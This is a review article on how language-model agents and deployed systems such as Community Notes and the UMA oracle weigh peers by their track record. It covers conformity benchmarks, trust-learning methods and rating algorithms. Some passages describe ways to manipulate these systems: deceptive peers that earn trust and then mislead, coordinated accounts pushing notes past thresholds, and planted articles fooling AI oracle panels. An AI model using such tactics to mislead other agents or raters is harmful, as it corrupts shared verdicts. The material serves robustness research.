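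Between these extremes, the results are mixed. Kohli weighted each model's vote by its accuracy and found almost no improvement over equal votes. On MNLI that was inevitable, because the models' accuracies ranged only from 64% to 72%. With weights so similar, any five models outvote any four, so the weights could only break the 11 ties. Log-odds weights based on the same accuracies couldn't have overturned a majority either.

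Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can make up for correlated errors among models, and reports that the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote's actual accuracy and its accuracy if the models' errors were independent. But following one model is also a weighting scheme, with zero weight on all the others, and on SNLI following the best model would have closed 46% of the gap. An agent would need an answer key to find that model, as it would to weight models by accuracy.

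Weights that account for correlations between models had inconsistent effects on accuracy. In Kohli's tests they raised it by 1.4 points on RewardBench and lowered it by 2.5 on AlphaNLI. Rozza and colleagues extended their method to allow for several models choosing the same wrong answer, which lowered accuracy by about half a point. Li and Hai's thresholds gave the most encouraging result, but the gain from modelling correlations was small. Ai, Rozza and Kohli all tested weights on models released before 2026, so it isn't clear how much these methods would improve accuracy with newer ones.

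Adding different models to a panel can provide information that reweighting the existing ones cannot. Chen found that a varied panel beat a more correlated one built from a single model when individual answers were similar in quality. But a varied panel can still do worse than its best member if the members differ greatly in ability. In September 2026, Fortuna and Bertalanič selected the best five-model panels from eight open models of up to 20 billion parameters. With equal votes, these panels scored 83.2% on average, while the strongest member, gpt-oss-20b, scored 86.8% alone.

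Results for numerical estimates were better. Five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each from a different developer, estimated quantities that are hard to look up. The best model was typically wrong by a factor of about 63, and the average of all five by a factor of about 28. Averaging, unlike voting, can cancel errors in opposite directions.

An agent that combines answers by vote may need both different models and unequal weights. Suppose a panel of frontier models gives a joint answer that is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions. The agent adds three weaker models that are each right 75% of the time and err independently of the panel and of one another. If the joint answer and the three models each get one vote, with a coin flip for ties, accuracy falls to 88.6%. If the agent instead weights each vote by its log-odds of being right, it overrules the panel only when all three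 weaker models oppose it, and accuracy rises to 92.8%.

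## Tests of language-model agents that decide which peer to trust

In many multi-agent systems, one model reads the other agents' answers, sometimes along with their past answers, and then writes its own, with no voting rule. Nobody explicitly sets how much weight each answer gets, so researchers have to infer it by varying what the other agents say and checking whether the model's answer changes. This literature calls the other agents peers, however accurate they are.

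### Conformity

Conformity means changing an answer to match what others have said. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, measured it with BenchForm, a set of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. A model answers each question alone, then again after six simulated peers have all given the same answer. The conformity rate is the share of the model's correct solo answers that become wrong once the peers are present.

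In the simplest version of BenchForm, the peers have no history and give a wrong answer. In another, they give right answers for five rounds and then a wrong one. In a third, they give wrong answers for five rounds and then the right one. BenchForm never marks past answers as right or wrong, so the model can judge the peers only by its own knowledge. The table gives the conformity rates.

| Model | Wrong peers, no record | Wrong peers, good record | Right peers, bad record |
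|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

A good record made the wrong answer more persuasive to four of the five models. The last column covers cases where the model gives up a correct answer that all six peers support, which is odder than conformity. Even an agent that knew the peers had been wrong five times in a row would rarely be justified in doing this. If it initially considered every level of reliability equally likely, it would now expect the peers to be right one time in seven. On a four-option question, their support would then halve the odds that an answer was correct. An agent that was 70% sure of its own answer would become 54% sure, and should still keep it.

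Some of these changes may be unrelated to trust. A long prompt alone can change a model's answers, and none of the versions includes a neutral history of the same length.

A low conformity rate can also mean that a model ignores correct peers. Llama 3.1 70B hardly ever adopted its peers' answer, and it corrected only 12% of its own mistakes when all six peers were right. Qwen2-7B adopted the peers' answer on almost every question, whether they were right or wrong. Asking a model to double-check its answer had mixed effects. When peers with a good record gave wrong answers, this request cut the conformity rate of Llama 3 70B from 44.4% to 22.8% but raised that of Qwen2 72B from 30.5% to 45.0%.

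Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, varied the peers' records more finely. A peer's record here is how often it agreed with the model in earlier rounds, from 0% to 100%. Their test, KAIROS, first collects the model's answers to 3,000 questions and then uses them to construct the peers. KAIROS measures how many right answers the model keeps and how many wrong ones it corrects.

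| Qwen2.5-14B | Peers never agreed before | Peers always agreed before |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a right answer when peers give a plausible wrong one | 67.5% | 54.0% |
| Keeps a right answer when peers give an implausible wrong one | 73.6% | 51.2% |
| Corrects a wrong answer when peers give the right one | 67.1% | 72.5% |

Past agreement made the model more likely to adopt its peers' answers, but mostly the wrong ones. Normally, a peer's agreement with a model that is usually right is some evidence that the peer is accurate. KAIROS removes that connection by choosing each peer's current behaviour at random, so a peer is right about a third of the time whatever its record. Ignoring such peers is close to the best policy. Under the best training method, models averaged 65.6% alone and 60.7% with peers, but this drop doesn't show that better peers would also have lowered the score.

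The 2026 version of *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models* reports that larger models resist misleading peers better than smaller ones do, and that suitable prompts strengthen the larger models' resistance. Carefully designed training makes smaller models more accurate and harder to mislead.

### Swapping the peers' roles

BenchForm and KAIROS show that a record can influence a model not trained to use one. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model would learn to use a record if doing so made it more accurate.

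Zhou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two 3-billion-parameter models, rewarding correct final answers. They gave a model two peers with a history of five rounds. One peer was right in every past round and again on the current question, and the other was always wrong. In one version the models saw only the peers' current answers, and in the other they also saw the peers' reasoning. A model that always followed the peer with the better record would have scored 100%.

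Two tests then changed how the peers answered the current question. In the swap test, the peer that had always been right gave a wrong answer, and the other gave the right one. A model that followed the peers' past records would score 0%. In the all-wrong test, both peers gave wrong answers.

| Model and task | Peers show | Trained to answer alone | Normal | Swapped | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
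| Qwen2.5-3B, maths | Answers | 64.9% | 73.0% | 62.2% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, maths | Reasoning too | 64.9% | 86.5% | 81.1% | 48.7% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, maths | Answers | 37.8% | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, maths | Reasoning too | 37.8% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, code | Answers | 63.5% | 75.7% | 67.6% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, code | Reasoning too | 63.5% | 86.5% | 89.2% | 32.4% |
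| Llama 3.2-3B, code | Answers | 43.2% | 59.5% | 51.4% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, code | Reasoning too | 43.2% | 83.8% | 85.1% | 20.3% |

The swap changed accuracy by at most 11 points, and accuracy rose in three of the eight cases, so the models had mostly ignored the record and judged the current answers on their merits. People show a related bias when they give a weaker partner too much say despite seeing both scores. In the normal maths test with answers only, Llama 3.2-3B scored 43.2%, below the roughly 50% it would have got by picking a peer at random.

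When both peers were wrong, accuracy fell by 30 to 68 points. Part of that drop was unavoidable, because the models no longer had a peer who was right. Compared with models trained to answer alone, accuracy was 24 to 60 points lower with answers only and 5 to 31 points lower with reasoning. Zhou and colleagues call this severe conformity, but choosing between the peers' answers was a sensible strategy during training, when one of the two was always right.

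### Judging the record first

Zhou and colleagues' remedy, Epistemic Context Learning, splits the task into two stages:

1. The model sees only the past rounds and writes a summary of how reliable each peer is.
2. The model sees that summary, the current question and the peers' current answers, but not the past rounds, and then gives its own answer.

Hiding the current answers in the first stage forces the model to base its summary on the record. In one version, the model writes the summary freely, while in another it must also name the most trustworthy peer and is rewarded in training for naming the right one. With the second version, Qwen2.5-3B improved from 73.0% to 81.1% on maths and from 75.7% to 89.2% on code when it saw only the peers' answers. When it also saw their reasoning, it got every question right.

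The separation matters as much as the reward. When Zhou and colleagues gave the same reward to a model that saw everything at once, its accuracy on the answers-only code test fell from 75.7% to 55.4%. The model had learned to guess the reliable peer from the current answers.

The next experiment tested larger models with four peers, using 90 questions from the knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro and 40 from GPQA, a set of hard science questions. In the adversarial version, one peer was always right and the other three were always wrong. Qwen3-4B with the two-stage method scored 82.2% on MMLU-Pro, while Qwen3-30B, which saw the peers' current answers but not their record, scored 75.6%. Gemini 3 Pro improved from 90% to 100% on GPQA with no extra training, a gain of four questions.

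### When a trusted peer turns out wrong

The swap test should make a model that relies on the record perform worse, and it does. The table compares the two-stage method with models that saw no record, on adversarial MMLU-Pro questions with answers only. The last column gives the share of questions on which the swap would have to occur to erase the method's entire advantage.

| Model | No record | Two stages | Two stages, swapped | Break-even share |
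|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 70.0% | 82.2% | 63.3% | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.1% | 83.3% | 62.2% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.3% | 87.8% | 77.8% | 45% |
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 87.8% | 78.9% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 97.8% | 66.7% | 43% |

Zhou and colleagues treat the drop in accuracy after a swap as confirmation that the models now use the record, but it is also a drawback of using the record. On these questions, using it is still worthwhile unless trusted peers fail very often, though some of the gains amount to only three or four questions. On GPQA, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 97.5% to 35.0% after the swap, so the method would lose its advantage if swaps happened on just 16% of questions. The free summaries were also riskier for some models. With them, Gemini 3 Flash fell by 50 points on MMLU-Pro instead of 31.

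These break-even shares apply if failures are random, but a deceptive peer's failures would not be. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a peer with a good record might later fail or become compromised.

GPT-5-mini lost the least after a swap on MMLU-Pro, which the paper attributes to the model's ability to check answers itself. A weaker model can gain more from a good peer but is less able to detect that peer's mistakes.

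Perfectly consistent peers also make it unusually easy to tell from the record which peer is better. In the example prompts, the history shows past questions and the peers' answers but no answer key, so the model has to work out who was right. If a model answers two-option questions correctly 80% of the time and picks the peer it agreed with more often over five rounds, it will choose an always-right peer over an always-wrong one 94% of the time. If the peers instead have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and err independently, it will choose the better one only about 73% of the time, assuming it breaks ties at random.

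Models are also worse at identifying the reliable peer when the past questions are hard, so they judge peers least accurately in the subjects where they most need help. On MMLU-Pro, most models named the reliable peer more than 90% of the time. On GPQA, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B did so only 40% to 53% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Zhou and colleagues also ran a more natural version, in which the peers were real models answering as well as they could. These were Gemini 3 Flash and three much weaker models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. When models saw only the peers' answers, naming the best peer first raised average accuracy across eight models by 3.5 points on MMLU-Pro and 6.6 on GPQA. With the artificial peers, the gain was 7 to 8 points on both benchmarks.

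Even in this version, one peer was far better than the rest, so the test doesn't show how well the method separates peers of similar ability. The method also didn't help when the best peer was the same model as the one it advised. With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, accuracy on GPQA fell from 92.5% to 85.0%, a loss of three questions. Zhou and colleagues suspect that a peer with the same knowledge adds little.

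### A record that fades

An agent that learns the correct answers afterwards can use them to score its peers, rather than relying on its own knowledge. *Σ-Mem* (Feng, Yang and Poria, 2026) presents a memory for this case that keeps a separate record for each peer on each kind of question.

The system turns each question $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, scaled to length 1, so that similar questions point in similar directions. Each peer $p$ has a table of numbers $M_p$ that starts at zero. After each question, the system sets $c_p=1$ if the peer was right and $c_p=-1$ if it was wrong, then updates the table:

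$$M_p\leftarrow\gamma M_p+\eta\,c_p\,\phi(x)\phi(x)^{\top}.$$

The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes old evidence fade, and $\eta$ sets how much each new result counts. The peer's score on a new question is $\phi(x)^{\top}M_p\,\phi(x)$. Writing out all the past updates gives

$$s_p(x)=\eta\sum_i\gamma^{a_i}\,c_{p,i}\,\bigl(\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x_i)\bigr)^2,$$

where $a_i$ is the number of questions answered since question $i$. The score is therefore a count of past successes minus past failures, in which recent results and results on similar questions count for more. If maths and history questions point in unrelated directions, a peer's mistakes in history don't affect its score in maths.

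Faster fading lets the agent notice changes sooner but makes the scores more sensitive to luck. Suppose a peer that was right 90% of the time starts being wrong 90% of the time on the same kind of question. Its average score turns negative after seven questions with $\gamma=0.9$ and after 69 with $\gamma=0.99$.

A second table, $G$, records which peers succeed and fail together. The system subtracts the average result of all the peers from each peer's result, which gives $q_p=c_p-\bar c$. It then updates the table by

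$$G\leftarrow\gamma_G\,G+\eta_G\,qq^{\top}$$

and resets the diagonal to 1. If two peers are wrong and a third is right, the entry linking the first two rises. But if all the peers are wrong, every $q_p$ is zero and the failure adds nothing to the table. The second record therefore can't warn the agent about mistakes that its whole panel shares.

The system chooses an answer by having a central model judge how far to trust each peer's response. As the model judges each response, the system adjusts the model's internal activity according to that peer's record. It then uses $G$ to adjust the judgements, so that evidence for one peer also counts in favour of peers that tend to succeed when that peer does. The system can also skip the central model and either follow the peer with the highest score or weight the peers' votes by their scores.

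### Results when the reliable peer changes

Feng and colleagues tested the memory on 2,685 maths, coding and document-based questions. The three peers were small models with different strengths. To change which peer was reliable, the researchers took the questions that the best peer on each benchmark got right and another peer got wrong, then swapped the two peers' answers on 0%, 50%, 70% or 90% of them. The table also includes a simple fading tally, which keeps one success rate per peer regardless of question type.

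| Method | No swaps | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B judging answers | 61.0% | 52.9% | 50.5% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with Σ-Mem | 63.9% | 56.4% | 62.7% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B judging answers | 66.5% | 68.9% | 69.7% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with Σ-Mem | 71.8% | 66.0% | 71.4% | 77.0% |
| Fading tally | 51.4% | 58.2% | 67.3% | 75.2% |
| Best single peer in hindsight | 55.7% | 62.9% | 69.7% | 75.8% |

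At 90%, the memory raised the weakest central model's accuracy by 25 points. But the swaps had also made one peer the best overall by a wide margin, and the simple tally identified that peer almost as well as the memory did. With the memory, only one of the five central models beat that peer's accuracy of 75.8%. With no swaps, the peers had different strengths, and separate records for each kind of question helped much more. All five central models then beat the tally by at least 12 points.

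At 50%, the memory lowered the accuracy of four of the five central models by 2 to 4 points. Feng and colleagues say the mechanism did not fail, because the history was ambiguous and the memory recorded it faithfully. But an agent should give an ambiguous record little weight. The system relied on the memory too much, and these models would have done better by judging the answers without it.

The swap rate stayed the same throughout each test, so the results show how the system handles one lasting change, but not how it would handle a peer whose reliability kept changing.

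Weighting votes by the memory's scores also improved accuracy on 17,403 questions from six new benchmarks, from 59.1% with a simple majority vote to between 60.9% and 61.0%. Nearly all of the gain came from BIG-Bench Hard, where one peer was right 29% of the time and the other two only 11% and 13%. Weighting made little difference on the other five benchmarks, where the peers were closer in ability.

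All these results depend on the system learning, after each decision, whether every peer was right, including those it didn't follow. When Feng and colleagues revealed the correct answers for a random share of questions, accuracy improved as that share rose from 5% to 100%. In practice, the missing feedback may not be random, because an agent is more likely to learn that a computer program failed than that a piece of advice was bad.

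### Credentials, confidence and arguments

Without feedback or a useful record, a model may judge its peers by how they present themselves. In *From Single to Societal*, Li, Liu and Feng study whether an agent's assigned persona affects how others receive its opinion. Developers often assign personas to make agents behave differently from one another, but if other agents treat a persona as a credential, it can change an agent's influence without making its answers more accurate.

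In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues tested a representative agent that combines its peers' views into a final decision. Its accuracy fell when it faced more adversaries, more capable peers or longer arguments. Giving more weight to a capable peer makes sense if that peer is honest. Argument length is a much poorer guide, because a language model can argue at length for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

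A peer's stated confidence can be just as uninformative. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, four peers give four different answers when asked which property of a sound wave stays the same as it enters a denser medium, and each presents its answer as beyond doubt. People working in pairs can often use each other's confidence to decide who is right, but this works only if confidence varies with accuracy.

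On Zhou and colleagues' adversarial GPQA questions, such arguments lowered the accuracy of models that saw no record. GPT-5-mini scored 82.5% alone, 87.5% after seeing the peers' answers, and 75.0% when it also saw their reasoning. A two-stage method, in which the model judged the record first, brought it back up to 85.0%. With only 40 questions these differences are rough, but GPT-5.2 showed a similar pattern, falling from 92.5% to 87.5% when it saw the reasoning and recovering to 90.0% with the two-stage method.

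## Deployed systems that weight contributors by their record

The peers in these tests followed a script or answered as well as they could, and none stood to gain from being trusted. Contributors to a live system know that their record matters and can change their behavior. The best-documented example is Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X (formerly Twitter) add context to misleading posts. Volunteers propose short notes and rate one another's as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An algorithm then uses the ratings to select the notes that everyone sees. The system launched in January 2021 as Birdwatch, and X publishes its code and data.

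### Separating quality from viewpoint

If X simply counted votes, the larger political camp could decide which notes appear. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model that Twitter chose instead, a form of matrix factorization. It scores each rating from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful) and predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n.$$

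Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, $i_u$ is the rater's leniency, and $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints. The algorithm infers these viewpoints from past ratings, without anyone labeling them, and the scale usually resembles a political one. The note's score is $i_n$, which must be at least 0.40 for the note to appear in public.

The algorithm minimizes the squared prediction errors plus a penalty of 0.15 times the square of each of the first three terms and 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint. Because the penalty is heavier for a high note score than for a strong viewpoint, the algorithm attributes support to shared viewpoint where possible.

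Suppose $\mu+i_u$ is 0.2 for every rater, raters have viewpoints of either 0.5 or −0.5, and ten of them call a note helpful. With the raters' values held fixed, the note's score depends on who they are:

| Raters at 0.5 | Raters at −0.5 | Note's score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.70 |

In the first case, additional "helpful" ratings from the same side would leave the score at 0.33. Raters who share a viewpoint behave somewhat like copies of one source, so a rating from the other side adds more evidence. But the second row shows how much can depend on one person. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that X now also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side.

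An earlier version of Birdwatch gave every rater an equal vote and selected notes that at least 84% of them called helpful. Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, compared this supermajority rule with matrix factorization in a survey in December 2021. Notes chosen by matrix factorization made people 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the supermajority rule. The researchers also used this survey to choose between algorithms, which biases the result in favour of the winner. In a later survey with different notes, the reduction for matrix factorization was 26%.

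### Scoring the raters

After a first round of scoring, X scores the raters and repeats the calculation without those who did badly. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, part of the system's documentation as it stood in 2024, gives the formula

$$\frac{s-10h}{t}.$$

A rater has made $t$ valid ratings, $s$ of which matched the note's final status, and has rated $h$ extremely abusive notes helpful. A rating is normally valid only if the note ends up with a verdict of helpful or not helpful, and the rater gave the rating within 48 hours and before the note's first verdict. The timing rules stop raters from building a record by copying known results.

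A rater needs at least ten ratings, one of them valid, and a score of at least 0.66 to count in the second round. A rater who matched the verdict on 15 of 20 notes scores 0.75 and passes. If the same rater had also called one extremely abusive note helpful, the score would drop to 0.25. Raters who write notes must also have a good enough record as writers. In the 2022 data, the filters removed about half of all raters and ratings.

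The resulting weight is either one or zero. The method resembles one round of the Dawid–Skene loop and also lacks known correct answers to check against, so a high score shows that a rater often agrees with the eventual verdict, which may be wrong.

### Accuracy, coverage and delay

Checks against outside evidence are encouraging but narrow. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Matthew Allen and others that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines to be entirely accurate.

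Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, report that X had published only 8.3% of all Community Notes submitted by January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours. They also cite a study in which 74% of misleading posts with accurate notes never displayed them. Delay matters because posts get about 50% fewer reposts if a note appears within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer if it takes about 48.

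Some of this loss is deliberate, because Wojcik and colleagues preferred missing good notes to publishing bad ones. A shortage of ratings probably adds to it. In Truong and colleagues' simulations with realistic numbers of ratings, the algorithm hid more than 40% of helpful notes even when every rater was honest. In a smaller simulation where everyone rated every note, the algorithm hid 1.3% of helpful notes.

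### Raters who follow the expected verdict

In 2022, Twitter announced that new contributors would start with a "Rating Impact" of zero and could write notes only after reaching five. They gain points when their ratings match a note's eventual verdict and lose points when they don't. A rater who thinks a note is accurate but expects others to reject it can protect their score by rejecting it too, or by rating a less divisive note instead.

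*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found signs of both. After the change, raters on the less common side of the viewpoint scale moved closer to the centre, from an average distance of 0.52 to 0.41. The share of their ratings that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters. Among 1,202 people active before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and their alignment with the notes' viewpoints fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

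The findings fit strategic conformity but don't prove it, because less partisan ratings could also be fairer ratings. At about the same time, Twitter also relaxed its definition of a helpful note, and Elon Musk bought the company that October.

Alimohammadi and colleagues suggest weighting raters by how predictable they are after accounting for their viewpoint and leniency. Each rater's weight is the inverse of the variance of the remaining prediction errors, so a consistent dissenter keeps their influence. This reduced the median error in predicting the following week's ratings by 28%, and the mean error by 6%. These figures measure how well the model predicts ratings, not whether the ratings are correct. Someone who always votes with one side is easy to predict, so they could get a large weight without checking any facts.

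### Raters who try to change the verdict

Other contributors try to control the outcome. Reporters at Columbia University's Tow Center, writing in CJR's *Get Noted* (2025), describe a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note on one of the channel's X posts. The note had earned helpful status in about three hours, but about a day after the appeal it went back to needing more ratings. The reporters found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and one other.

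The timing doesn't prove that subscribers caused the change, but voting the note down would not have hurt their rater scores under the published formula. The formula excludes ratings given after a note's first verdict, unless the verdict later reverses, and ratings on notes that end without a verdict. The excluded ratings still affect the note itself.

A rater can also earn trust and then exploit it. Someone who has matched the verdict on 180 of 200 notes could go against the verdict on the next 72 and still score above 0.66, because the formula gives old and new ratings equal weight. The guarantees against misleading sources don't apply to X, because it has no known correct answers to check ratings against.

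One person with several accounts can do more damage. Selvam and colleagues studied whether coordinated accounts could make a note appear to have support from both sides. Using data up to January 2025, they calculated that fewer than ten extra ratings could have moved as many as 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the display threshold. They tested only the core model, without X's other safeguards, such as its checks for accounts with suspiciously similar rating patterns.

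Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes, and X has since added a defence based on their analysis. It recalculates each note's score using only ratings that X asked contributors to give, and blocks the note if the new score differs too much from the original. An attacker can't choose whom X asks, so if X asked a random 1% of contributors, the attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts, each with a verified phone number.

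Filtering raters by their record can fail even without coordination. Truong and colleagues simulated 10,750 raters, some of whom voted down notes they recognized as helpful. The filter removed most of these raters when there were few of them. Once they made up about 12% of all raters and consistently voted this way, they changed the consensus that the filter used to judge everyone. The algorithm then published only unhelpful notes. The simulation doesn't show how common such raters are on X.

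### AI-written notes

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed increasing the supply of notes by letting language models write them while only people rated them. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. A new AI writer must pass automatic checks on its 50 most recent notes for working links, abusive language and likely helpfulness before contributors see any of its work.

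After that, the writer's record determines how many notes it can submit. Its hit rate is the share of its notes rated helpful minus the share rated not helpful, usually over 14 days. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. The short window lets X respond to a decline sooner than the rater formula allows.

Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, report that their AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed notes in June 2026, while using 22% of all ratings. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had no human proposal and 30% had no AI proposal, so AI and human writers often covered different posts.

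Outside evaluations are more mixed. In Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), people rated 13.1% of an AI writer's notes helpful and 1.1% unhelpful, compared with 18.0% and 4.1% of human notes. The AI writer submitted its notes later and so received fewer ratings, which lowers scores under X's algorithm. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* analyzed seven months of data and found that AI writers needed 304 ratings for each successful correction, compared with 908 for human writers.

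These figures measure approval and effort rather than accuracy. X trained its AI writer partly on notes that people had found helpful, and the writer deletes notes that early ratings suggest will fail. This improves its record but can't correct errors that raters miss. The 97% accuracy figure comes from before X admitted AI writers, so it doesn't cover their notes.

### Who gets scored

A writer's record can also influence whether anyone rates their next note. A note effectively needs ten ratings to be displayed, and 54% of notes without a verdict have fewer. X gives top writers priority when it asks contributors for ratings, and 3.5% of active human writers qualify. Community Notes' 2024 documentation also lists an author's record among the criteria for choosing which notes to show raters.

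Suppose an established writer and a newcomer write equally good notes, and 30% of each writer's notes would win approval if enough people rated them. If 80% of the established writer's notes get enough ratings but only 30% of the newcomer's do, their success rates will be 24% and 9%. An agent that compared only these rates would conclude that the newcomer writes worse notes.

X partly corrects for this with AI writers by excluding from the hit rate any notes that have no verdict and fewer than ten ratings. Still, an AI writer can use the largest feed of candidate posts only if its helpful notes have outnumbered its unhelpful ones by at least 100 over the past 90 days, so writers with good records get more chances to add to them. The record also belongs to an account, and an operator can change the program behind that account or run several at once.

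### Votes weighted by money

A prediction market needs a way to settle what happened, called an oracle, before it can pay its traders. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes the UMA oracle that Polymarket uses. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit. If nobody disputes the answer within a set period, between two hours and two days, it stands. About 1.5% of proposals are disputed. Holders of UMA's digital token settle these disputes by voting, and their votes count in proportion to their stakes. They submit hidden votes and reveal them later so that they can't copy one another, and those who vote incorrectly lose money.

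Weighting votes by money removes the advantage of having many accounts, because ten accounts with 100 tokens each have the same voting power as one with 1,000. Newcomers also don't need a record. But owning more tokens doesn't make someone more likely to be right. If a simple majority decides and one holder casts 40% of the votes, that holder needs only just over a sixth of the remaining votes to win.

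The penalty has the same weakness as Rating Impact. The vote settles the answer, so an "incorrect" vote is in practice a vote for the losing side. A voter who expects a large holder to back the wrong answer can avoid a loss by backing it too. UMA's defence is that buying enough tokens to control the result should cost more than anyone could gain from it. That becomes harder to ensure as people bet more, and Polymarket's trading volume exceeded $33 billion in 2025.

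In a May 2026 thesis, Kota proposed using panels of AI agents to settle the easier questions and leaving the rest to people. Kota tested GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B on 1,189 Kalshi prediction market questions whose outcomes were already known. All three models received the same search results.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single model (DeepSeek V3) | 82.42% |
| Vote weighted by the models' confidence | 83.43% |
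| Models debate before answering | About 76% |

The weighted vote got only about twelve more questions right than the best model. The models' errors were correlated at 0.53 to 0.69, so voting could correct few of them. Debate made the results worse because models switched from correct answers to wrong ones that other models had stated confidently.

Agreement was more useful for deciding which questions to settle automatically. When all three models agreed with high confidence, which happened on 47% of questions, they were right 97.87% of the time. On the other questions, which Kota would send to human arbitrators, the weighted vote was right only about 71% of the time. The proposal would still have settled about twelve questions wrongly without human review. Because the models share their search results, one false article could mislead all three, and someone with money on the outcome would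 have a reason to publish it.
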